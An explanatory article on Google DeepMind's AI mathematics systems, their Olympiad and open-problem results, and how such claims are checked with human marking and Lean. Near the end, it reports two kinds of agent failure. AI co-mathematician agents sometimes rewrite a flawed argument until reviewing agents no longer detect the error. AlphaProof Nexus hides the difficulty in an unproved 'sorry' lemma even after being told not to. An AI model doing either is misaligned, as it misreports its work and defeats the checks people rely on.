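# Google DeepMind on AI solving mathematics: its claims, its leaders' forecasts and the record

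## What Google DeepMind has claimed, and how such claims are checked

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It became famous for AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and then AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Since January 2024 it has also announced a series of results in mathematics. In the first, its geometry system AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 test problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO), the yearly contest for school students. In the latest, from December 2026, a team of AI agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools and revise their own output, proved a new theorem. The theorem is one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a group of predictions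 in number theory from the 1980s. Hassabis and the company's head of science, Pushmeet Kohli, have said publicly what they think such results mean and what they expect next.

### The announcements

- January 2024: AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems.
- July 2024: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, for 28 points and a silver-medal standard, as IT-Online reported.
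- February 2025: AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 84% of the Olympiad's geometry questions from 2000 to 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*
- May 2025: AlphaEvolve, which writes computer programs and improves them by selection, beat the best known answer on 20% of more than fifty open problems, by the count that Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, gives.
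- July 2025: Gemini Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini models that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, solved five of six Olympiad problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, made the announcement.
- September 2025: the company reported new solutions to equations that describe fluids, which Kohli counts as a step towards one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize on each.
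- November 2025: AlphaEvolve improved on the best known answer to 23 of 67 problems and equalled it on 36, in a study that Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes.
- January 2026: outside mathematicians posted two preprints that drew on DeepMind's systems, one about permutations and one about spheres inside abstract spaces, as Quanta Magazine also reports.
- February 2026: Aletheia, a research agent, produced several results, one of them on a question from the catalogue of over a thousand that Paul Erdős posed.
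- 25 November 2026: Cogentic, a team of agents from Google Research and Google DeepMind, produced six papers in a day, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*.
- Late November 2026: Google researchers working with Gemini 4 proved the three-dimensional case of the Hadwiger covering conjecture, a decades-old problem, as Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* mentions.
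- 2 December 2026: Cogentic, under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture.

Kohli told Quanta Magazine that DeepMind had been trying to solve mathematical problems with AI since 2018. DeepMind released its first results in pure mathematics in December 2021, with *Exploring the beauty of pure mathematics in novel ways* (2021), and people proved them.

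One of those results concerned knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop. Some invariants come from a knot's geometry and others from algebra, and nobody knew how the two kinds were related. The DeepMind team trained a model to look for a pattern linking them and found that the signature, an algebraic invariant, depended on the geometry. The team then used attribution techniques, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. With their help, Marc Lackenby of Oxford arrived at a new quantity, the natural slope, and the collaborators then proved exactly how signature and geometry are related.

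The other result was a conjecture. Geordie Williamson of Sydney used patterns found by machine learning to propose an algorithm that, if correct, would settle a nearly forty-year-old question about permutations. A computer confirmed the algorithm on more than 3 million examples. This is good evidence but not a proof, because a single counterexample would disprove the conjecture.

### Who speaks for the company

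Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. He was chief executive of Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026, when he became its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Hassabis was therefore chief executive when he made a forecast in May 2026 and chairman when he made one in October.

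Kohli came from Microsoft Research and set up DeepMind's AI for Science programme at Hassabis's urging. He is now vice president of science at Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other organisations. Both men know the systems from the inside, but they also have a commercial interest in the systems looking impressive, so it matters how outsiders can check their claims.

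### Set problems, open problems and forecasts

The company and its leaders have made three kinds of claim: that a system solved set problems, that it solved open problems, and that AI will soon solve famous ones.

A set problem is one whose answer somebody already knows. To confirm a claim that a system has solved one, a competent marker has to find the solution correct, and the system must have worked without the answer and without help. Evidence that the solution was in the training data, or that a person steered the attempt, would invalidate the claim. For this reason, the organisers of First Proof, a challenge in February 2026, chose ten research-level questions that were unlikely to have appeared in training data. The choice of problems also affects the score. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems, or 83%, while TechRepublic puts the same system at 54% of all the Olympiad's geometry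 questions from 2000 to 2024. Both figures may be correct, since they cover different sets of problems.

An open problem is a question to which no one has published an answer, so a proposed proof can't be checked against a known solution. The proof has to be both correct and new, so the claim fails if the argument has a gap or if an old paper already contains the result. Quanta Magazine notes that much of AI's apparent power in earlier years came from resurfacing forgotten proofs in obscure references. Some open problems ask for an object, such as the best arrangement of points on a grid. These are easier to check because anyone can measure the object and compare it with the record.

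Even a confirmed proof doesn't show how often the system fails. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one of AlphaEvolve's outside collaborators, warned of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The study of 67 problems gives a better picture of failures than most announcements because it also includes the eight problems on which AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known answer.

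A forecast should specify an event that everyone would recognise and a date by which it should happen. Kohli wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. That event is clear, but without a deadline the forecast can never be proved wrong. He also predicted dozens of "Nobel Prize–level" breakthroughs within five years. That forecast has a deadline, but someone will have to decide which results qualify.

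### How people check a proof

The Olympiad has the most settled procedure. It has run since 1959, and each country sends up to six students. They face six problems over two days, covering algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum score of 42. Luong and Lockhart explain that the top half of contestants win medals and about 8% win gold.

Coordinators, the mathematicians who mark the papers, decide how many of the seven points a solution earns. According to a coordinator's post, *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, they use a confidential marking scheme, consider the views of the leaders who accompany the national teams, and consult other coordinators and the "problem captains" to keep the marking consistent. DeepMind says coordinators graded its 2025 solutions on the same criteria as the students'. The post also describes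 the 2025 closing party, where representatives of AI companies walked round with laptops and asked coordinators to judge scripts on the spot. A solution approved this way may well be correct, but its mark hasn't been cross-checked as a student's would be.

Marking also covers only the written solution. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said that the organisation could not validate the methods behind the AI results, how much computing power they used, whether people were involved, or whether the results could be reproduced. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* adds that models often generate several solutions and submit the one they grade highest, which is like letting several students work separately and hand in only the best paper. The solutions can still be correct, but these issues weaken the comparison with a student who had one attempt.

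Open problems have no marking scheme, so specialists traditionally check a proof by reading it line by line. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil and his colleagues did this with a proof from a DeepMind system in the work behind one of the January 2026 preprints. Besides checking for errors, they saw a structure in the proof that suggested how to generalise it. Specialists can also say whether a result is new and whether it matters.

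AI systems now write mathematics faster than specialists can read it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, DeepMind's rival, released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others within four days, and describes repairs as normal in frontier mathematics. A headline of 9 October in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, read "Cracks appear in OpenAI's wall of proofs". One paper in the release is 199 pages long, and the few people qualified to referee a paper like that have other work.

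### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which one can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. Mathematicians call this a formal proof, as opposed to a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. Here is a very small theorem in both forms.

| In prose | In Lean |
|---|---|
| For every integer *n*, the number *n* + *n* is even. | `theorem double_even (n : ℤ) : Even (n + n) :=` |
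| Proof: an integer is even if it equals *r* + *r* for some integer *r*. Take *r* to be *n*. | `⟨n, rfl⟩` |

The first line names the theorem, declares that `n` is an integer (`ℤ` means the integers) and, after the second colon, states what is to be proved. The second line, the proof, gives `n` as the required *r* and then uses `rfl`, short for reflexivity, to show that the two sides of the equation are identical. If the proof gave `n + 1` instead, Lean would report an error, because *n* + *n* does not equal (*n* + 1) + (*n* + 1).

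Longer proofs work the same way. A small core program checks each step against fixed rules of logic and accepts the file only if every step follows. An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, given Lean's axioms and any others the author has added. The added axioms need checking, because an author could in principle add the theorem itself as an axiom. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem relies on.

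DeepMind formalised the main theorems of its Cohen–Lenstra papers in the Lean 4 language and reported that the proofs use no axioms beyond Lean's own. Anyone with the code can rerun the check, list the axioms and compare the formal statements with those in the papers. Radar Digital reported that, as of 3 December, DeepMind had posted the papers and said the code would follow soon.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the theorem it is meant to express. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that for any whole number *n* greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so if somebody writes the theorem for natural numbers and forgets to rule zero out, the formal statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A system could then disprove a statement that looks at a glance like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean would correctly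 accept the disproof. Only a person who knows what Fermat meant would see that it doesn't apply to his theorem.

Kohli describes the same hazard in AI research agents generally, which tend to find solutions that violate unstated assumptions unless scientists specify the problem very precisely. The risk grows when a machine also translates the mathematics from ordinary language into a formal one, a process called autoformalisation. DeepMind used autoformalisation to train AlphaProof, adapting a Gemini model to translate problem statements into Lean and build a large library of practice problems. AlphaProof learned from these by reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a system's successful attempts, in this case proofs that passed Lean's check. A bad translation does little harm in training, since the garbled problem is still something to prove or disprove, but it could invalidate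 a published result.

How much a human reader still has to check depends on the statement. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to exclude them. The function's zeros govern how the primes are spaced. The formal statement of the result takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for a mistake or a trick, as Leech and colleagues point out. A specialist can read it in a few minutes. Across the release, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but four days later no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

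A Lean file also doesn't show who did the work. Faisal reports that Cogentic wrote its six November papers with no human involvement beyond the initial prompt, whereas Pagano guided the Cohen–Lenstra work and also used a second agent, Aletheia 2. The formal proofs could look identical. To judge how much a system did alone, outsiders need the prompts and the records of its attempts, which companies seldom release. OpenAI, for example, published its prompts for only ten of its October proofs.

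Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and its model Claude posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that checking the proof took less than 48 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the $1 million prize, has yet to decide who should get the money. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules were written before AI could do such things.

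## Competition results: the Mathematical Olympiad

### AlphaGeometry

DeepMind's first Olympiad system worked only on geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, describes the system's two parts. One is a symbolic engine, a conventional program that applies fixed rules of geometry to the facts in a problem to deduce new ones. The other is a small language model that suggests additions to the diagram.

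The system needs the language model because many geometry proofs depend on a point or line that isn't in the problem. An engine that only draws conclusions can't add one, and there are infinitely many to choose from. If the engine deduces everything it can without reaching the conclusion, the language model proposes one construction, such as a new point that completes a parallelogram, and the engine starts again with the larger diagram.

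Trinh and colleagues illustrate the loop with the simple problem of proving that a triangle *ABC* with *AB* = *AC* has equal angles at *B* and *C*.

1. The engine starts from *AB* = *AC*, finds nothing useful to deduce and stops.
2. The language model proposes a new point *D*, the midpoint of *BC*.
3. The engine now knows that *BD* = *DC*. Triangles *ABD* and *ACD* also share the side *AD*, so all three pairs of sides match and the triangles are congruent. Angle *ABD* therefore equals angle *ACD*.
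4. Since *D* lies on the line *BC*, these are the angles at *B* and *C* in the original triangle, which completes the proof.

The engine also does algebra. Suppose four segments have lengths *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, with *w*/*x* = *x*/*y* and *z*/*y* = *w*/*z*. Then *x*² = *wy* = *z*², so *x* = *z*. The engine finds such equalities by taking logarithms, which turns the ratios into linear equations, and solving those with Gaussian elimination. It handles angles similarly.

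Few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can read, so the team made its own training data. A program generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, and the engine deduced what it could from each. For every conclusion, the program then traced back to the smallest set of starting facts that the proof needed. Some proofs used points that were not part of the conclusion. For example, one proof that the line *HA* is perpendicular to *BC* went through two further points, *D* and *E*. The program moved such points out of the problem and into the solution, so the solver would have to invent them.

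After removing duplicates, the team had 100 million theorems with proofs, and 9 million of the proofs contained at least one invented point. It trained the language model on the whole set and then again on those 9 million. None of the test problems appeared in the data.

### How much the language model added

The test consisted of 30 Olympiad problems from 2000 onwards. The team left out a quarter of the eligible problems because the system's geometry language couldn't express them. AlphaGeometry solved 25, close to the 25.9 that an average gold medallist would have solved. The human figure is approximate because students earn part marks (four points out of seven counted as 0.57 of a problem), while the machine either solved a problem or didn't.

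The paper's abstract compares the 25 problems with the 10 that the previous best method solved. That method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, describes the diagram with coordinates, turns the facts into polynomial equations and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. It produces no proof that a person could read. But the paper also includes a stronger rival, the team's own engine with hand-written rules for adding points in place of the language model, which solved 18.

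Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues then retested Wu's method in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) and solved 15 problems, even though they couldn't enter four of the problems into their software. Fourteen of the fifteen took under five seconds each on a laptop. Both teams used existing geometry software, so the difference between the earlier result of 10 and the new result of 15 probably comes from how they entered the problems. Sinha and colleagues also ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine, without the language model, and together they solved 21.

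| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, in the original test | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| Wu's method, in the repeat test | 15 |
| *Average contestant* | *15.2* |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| Engine and Wu's method | 21 |
| *Average silver medallist* | *22.9* |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| *Average gold medallist* | *25.9* |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | 27 |

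Sinha and colleagues call their combination, which solved 21 problems on a laptop, a classic method. That is a bit generous, since the engine's algebra was new in AlphaGeometry, but the combination is still the fairest comparison for judging the language model. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the 21, so the two systems had 19 in common, and AlphaGeometry solved six that the combination didn't. Those six are a real contribution, but much smaller than the gap of fifteen in AlphaGeometry's abstract.

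DeepMind's next version, AlphaGeometry 2, did better than an average gold medallist on the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025).

### How AlphaProof works

Geometry is one of the Olympiad's four subjects. For the other three, algebra, number theory and combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging things), DeepMind built AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of AlphaProof. It appeared in *Nature* sixteen months after the system's first Olympiad.

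People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. AlphaProof treats this as a game, and its design follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. The position is the list of known facts and remaining goals, and a move is a tactic. Each move lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score better. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates how far the proof is from finished, and a search program uses these suggestions to decide which lines to explore.

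The network first learned from a large body of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 individual proof steps that people had written in Lean. Most of its ability came from the reinforcement learning that followed. Every chess game starts from the same position, but a system learning mathematics needs many starting points. These came from the autoformalised practice library, in which about a million problems in ordinary language had been translated into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them alternative versions of the same problem. AlphaProof practised by trying to prove or disprove these statements. The reinforcement learning used as much computing as 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days, and the translation used slightly more.

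For the hardest problems, AlphaProof does extra training specific to each problem. A Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and statements that might be useful intermediate steps. If the problem asks about all functions with some property, for instance, a variant might ask only about the simplest functions. AlphaProof trains on these variants while it keeps trying the original. Hubert and colleagues compare this to the mathematician George Pólya's advice to students to try an easier related problem first.

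The extra training helps, but it takes a lot of computation. On 258 past Olympiad problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 43.7% when it searched for an average of 12 chip-hours per problem. With 500 chip-days of training on variants, it solved 58.3%. The results also varied by subject, from 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra to only 20.3% in combinatorics.

### Silver standard in 2024

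DeepMind stopped the main training and fixed all the settings before the 2024 problems came out. It used AlphaGeometry 2 for the geometry problem and AlphaProof for the other five.

| Problem | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof solved it |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof solved it |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 solved it |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
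| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof solved it |

Four complete solutions earned 28 points, one short of gold. The two unsolved problems were both in combinatorics, which was consistent with the results on past problems. A student stuck on those two could still have earned a point for partial progress, which would have been enough for gold. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest of the year.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers judged AlphaProof's three solutions by the Olympiad's rules and gave them all full marks. This was unsurprising, because Lean had already confirmed that the proofs were correct. How much help the system had is more debatable.

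Experts helped the system by translating the five problems into Lean by hand, and after a day they still hadn't finished translating Problem 5. The judges had told DeepMind beforehand that they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems. Students also receive the paper in their own language. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved, so the human translators may not have affected the score.

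Some Olympiad problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions" with a certain property, but AlphaProof can only prove or disprove a definite statement. Another Gemini model therefore generated 500 candidate answers for each such problem. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. This step was automated, so it doesn't count as human help.

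The most serious objection to the result is the time it took. Students get four and a half hours for three problems, while AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem it solved, running on a large number of chips. A student with three days per problem would presumably do better too. The system could solve these problems, but it didn't earn a silver medal under the students' conditions.

### Gold standard in 2025

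A year later DeepMind no longer used Lean or the translators. Gemini Deep Think read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the 4.5-hour limit. It solved five of the six problems completely, for 35 points. At that year's contest, 67 of the 630 students won gold, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

Deep Think can follow several lines of reasoning at once and combine them before it answers. Luong and Lockhart write that the team trained this version with new reinforcement learning techniques on theorem-proving data. The team also gave it a collection of good solutions to other mathematics problems and general hints on how to approach the Olympiad.

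The commentary *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* points out that students get far more coaching than the hints and solutions provided, though critics could object that these were coaching too. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports that Vinay Ramasesh, a member of the team, said a Deep Think system without the hints or solutions had reached the same score. The problems were hard for the ordinary models of the time. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.5% of the marks, or about 13 points, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, earned 11.9%.

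When DeepMind moved away from Lean, it gave up the ability to have a computer check every step of its proofs, as it could in 2024. People had to read the 2025 proofs. Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the graders found them "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

### What the organisers certified, and the dispute with OpenAI

The IMO confirmed that DeepMind's answers were complete and correct, but Dolinar made clear that it had not confirmed how the system produced them. Outsiders therefore have only DeepMind's word that the system worked within the 4.5-hour limit and without human help.

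OpenAI announced the same score, 35. Its model also solved Problems 1 to 5 and missed Problem 6. OpenAI hadn't entered the official process. It ran its model on the published problems in two 4.5-hour sessions, without internet access or other tools, and had three former IMO medallists grade each proof independently (AFP, 2025).

OpenAI chose its own graders, and they didn't have the IMO's confidential marking scheme. This would matter a good deal for a proof with a small gap, because the scheme determines how many points to take off, but much less for a complete proof, which any competent marker should give seven points. Official grading didn't verify how DeepMind's model worked, so it gave DeepMind no advantage over OpenAI on that point.

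The two companies also disagreed about when to announce their results. OpenAI published on Saturday 19 July, just after the closing ceremony, and DeepMind on Monday 21 July. Hassabis said DeepMind had respected the IMO board's "original request" that laboratories wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received recognition. In remarks collected by the programmer Willison (2025), Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the ceremony, and that it had done so.

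Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI was outside the official process and may have received a different request. The Express Tribune reported that the organisers had asked the companies whose results they certified to publish on 28 July. DeepMind published a week earlier, so the organisers may have relaxed the request by then. The argument was about courtesy to the students and does not affect whether either set of proofs is correct.

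### Perfect scores in 2026

At the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, two Chinese companies reported the first perfect scores by AI. Xiaohongshu, the social media company also known as RedNote, reported that its model dots-note-3.0 scored 42 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). The model was still in beta and was the lightest in a family of three. Huawei also reported a perfect score (The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*).

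It is unclear whether DeepMind entered. Chen mentions the company only for its 2025 score, and The Standard noted that other laboratories might announce results in the following days.

### What a contest score can show

The organisers of the Mathematical Olympiad already have a solution to every problem they set. Each solution uses mathematics that a well-prepared school student could know, and is short enough for a very good student to find and write out in about an hour and a half. Contestants can therefore be sure that such a solution exists, whereas mathematicians working on an open problem cannot, because the statement may be false, or the proof may run to hundreds of pages or need ideas that nobody has had yet.

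The guarantee that a short proof exists suits machines particularly well, because searching for longer, or training on more variants of the problem, has a reasonable chance of finding it. Siddharth Bhat, one of Sinha's co-authors, compared Olympiad geometry to a chess endgame, "fixed with little wiggle room". AlphaProof's improvement with more computing is consistent with this, though even with 500 chip-days per problem it failed to solve about four in ten of the past problems.

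Contest scores still provide some good evidence. The problems are new each year and stay secret until the contest, so a system that solves them can't simply be repeating a published solution. Almost all of the world's best school mathematicians failed to solve Problem 6 in 2024, so AlphaProof's proof is hard to dismiss as routine. DeepMind also made large progress, even allowing for differences between the two years' problems. It went from scoring 28 points with translators and several days to scoring 35 points in ordinary language in 4.5 hours.

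Olympiad results are much weaker evidence of research ability than of skill at competition problems. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge in their own paper that competition problems draw on a fixed stock of mathematical concepts, while research keeps adding to it. Mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking, which the Olympiad doesn't test. Two companies have now reported full marks, so the Olympiad can't distinguish the strongest systems from one another either.

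## Research results: the open problems its systems have solved

Even a good system will fail on most of the open problems it tries, so the number it tried matters as much as the number it solved. DeepMind has given both figures for only some of its systems.

The systems also differ in how much human involvement they need. AlphaEvolve and the AI co-mathematician need a mathematician throughout. Aletheia and AlphaProof Nexus can work alone once given a question, as Cogentic did on its six papers of November 2026.

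### Search and assistance

AlphaEvolve searches for mathematical objects. A mathematician supplies a way to score candidates, and AlphaEvolve keeps rewriting programs to produce candidates with better scores. The moving sofa problem, for example, asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve worked on a variant where the shape must turn both left and right. If a shape gets through, the answer is at least that large, so AlphaEvolve can look for bigger ones. But it can't prove that nothing bigger exists by searching.

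In its first trial, AlphaEvolve beat the best known result on 20% of problems and matched it on roughly 75%. Rates like these are high partly because people pick problems that suit the method. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve put considerable effort into deciding what to run, and test smaller or related problems first.

The AI co-mathematician is DeepMind's workbench for research that involves proofs. A coordinating agent agrees on the question with the user, then assigns other agents to search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and review the drafts. Marc Lackenby, who had worked with DeepMind on knots in 2021, used it on several problems and settled one, Problem 21.10 in the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions in group theory.

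The problem concerns presentations, which define a group by listing generators and the equations, called relations, that they satisfy. For example, one generator *a* with the relation *a*⁴ = 1 gives a group of four elements. Without the relation, the powers of *a* never repeat and the group is infinite. The question in Problem 21.10 is whether every finite group has a finite presentation like this one, in which deleting any single relation makes the group infinite.

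Deleting relations from an arbitrary presentation until this happens does not always work, because deleting a relation can change the group. For example, the relations *a*⁴ = 1 and *a*⁶ = 1 together force *a*² = 1, so they give a group of two elements. Deleting either relation leaves a group that is still finite but larger, with six elements if the first is deleted and four if the second is.

Lackenby typed in the problem, and the system set one team of agents to prove the statement and another to disprove it. A reviewing agent found a flaw in the first attempted proof, so the system returned it with a warning. Lackenby read it anyway and saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy". As a specialist, he also knew how to fill the gap, and the system needed his correction to write a complete proof that the answer is yes. He then generalised the result.

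Lackenby's problem, 21.10, had been open for a few years at most. The notebook numbers its problems by issue, so this one belongs to the 21st, and the 20th came out only in 2022. Some press reports date the problem to 1965, but that is the year the notebook first appeared.

Zheng and colleagues don't give a success rate, though they say that some users found the tool less effective. They also describe a worrying failure in which an agent that can't repair an argument sometimes rewrites it until the reviewing agents no longer detect the error. In Lackenby's case, the flaw was still visible.

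### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary language. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, all built on Gemini Deep Think. A generator drafts a solution, a verifier looks for mistakes, and a reviser corrects the draft. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit.

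The separate verifier helps because a model often finds flaws in a finished solution that it missed while writing it. Feng and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning may lend misleading support to a wrong answer. The verifier also lets Aletheia report that it could not solve a problem. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60%, but more than 82% of those answers were correct.

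In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on every problem then marked "open" in the Erdős catalogue, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains. Each stage of checking reduced the number of results.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems Aletheia tried | 700 |
| Answers it returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that experts could mark definitely right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
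| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| New answers | 4 |

The verifier evidently misses many errors, since 137 of the 200 answers were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct only under an interpretation Erdős didn't intend, which often made the problem trivial.

For five of the 13 that remained, Aletheia had found the answer in existing papers. It solved four more itself, but others had already published solutions. One of these, Problem 397, was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. The answer to another, Problem 1089, was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed not to know they had answered one of Erdős's questions.

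This leaves four new answers, two of which solve only part of a longer problem. The abstract of the separate study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), reports five, after the team moved a further problem from "new" to "already known". The count of four comes from the slightly later paper and could fall again if somebody finds another old solution.

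The best of the four is Problem 1051, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. It concerns sequences of whole numbers that grow extremely fast, such as 2, 4, 16, 256, where each term is the square of the one before. Multiplying each term by the next and adding up the reciprocals of the products gives 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/4096 and so on. Aletheia proved that for any sequence with this kind of growth the total is irrational, meaning that no fraction equals it. Mathematicians then worked with Aletheia and Deep Think to generalise the result in a research paper. A separate project, *LeanMarathon* (2026), turned that paper into 8,513 lines of Lean, so a computer has checked the proof.

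Even so, DeepMind's own experts thought none of the four answers amounted to a research paper by itself. They concluded that many of these problems had stayed open "out of obscurity rather than difficulty". Bloom's catalogue was also changing quickly without Aletheia. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of those had been solved years earlier.

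Aletheia's strongest early result was a general formula for eigenweights, constants that arise in arithmetic geometry. Tony Feng, one of the project's leaders, and two co-authors had been studying these constants but could calculate only some examples. Aletheia found the formula using algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to them. People wrote the final paper, but Aletheia produced all of its mathematics. The paper grew out of a wider effort to test Aletheia on research problems, and Aletheia made no progress alone on most of them.

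Aletheia did much better on First Proof, the February 2026 challenge with ten research-level questions. A majority of assessors accepted six of its solutions, while OpenAI's internal model got about five right, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). By January DeepMind had a much stronger base model than the one used in the Erdős study, which may explain part of the improvement. The First Proof organisers also knew the answers to their questions, so Aletheia, like Olympiad contestants, was looking for proofs that definitely existed.

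### AlphaProof Nexus

AlphaProof Nexus avoids the long human marking process by working in Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system, came out as a preprint in May and in *Science* in October. The system starts from a Lean file that states the theorem and has the word `sorry` where the proof should be. Lean accepts `sorry` as a placeholder for anything, so the system must produce a file without it.

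A Gemini model edits the file, Lean reports errors, and the model tries again. The model can also pass smaller steps to AlphaProof, the system from the 2024 Olympiad. In the full version, many copies work at once and share their partial proofs. Lean can't measure how promising a partial proof is, so a cheaper Gemini model compares the partial proofs and rates them, much as chess players are rated.

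The team ran Nexus on 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems, and it solved nine. The nine come from seven numbered problems, two of which have two parts each. Two of the nine are variants of the main question, and one of those variants did not come from Erdős.

Problem 125, from 1996, concerns the sums of members of two sets. Set *A* contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, which begin 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27. Set *B* follows the same rule in base 4 and begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64. Adding a member of *A* to a member of *B* can produce every number from 0 to 61, but not 62 or 63. The largest member of *A* below 81 is 40 and the largest member of *B* below 64 is 21, so no sum lies between 40 + 21 = 61 and 64.

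Larger gaps occur where a power of 3 comes close to a power of 4. For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. Below these powers, the largest members of *A* and *B* are 121 and 85, which add up to 206. The sums therefore miss every number from 207 to 242.

The problem is whether the share of numbers up to *N* that are sums stays above some fixed positive level as *N* grows, despite such gaps. Nexus proved that it doesn't. Powers of 3 and 4 repeatedly come close to each other, and the gaps compound, so the share gets arbitrarily close to zero at suitable values of *N*.

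At first Nexus put the main argument into a single lemma (a helper theorem), which AlphaProof couldn't prove. Nexus then split the lemma up. One piece stated that suitable powers of 3 and 4 exist, and another that gaps appear near them. AlphaProof proved both pieces and then the original lemma.

When Nexus failed on other problems, it often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left `sorry` there, even after the team explicitly told it not to. In other failures, it left hallucinated lemmas unproved because it treated them as established results. A reader could easily miss such a gap in a long prose proof, but in Lean the `sorry` remains and the file doesn't count as a proof.

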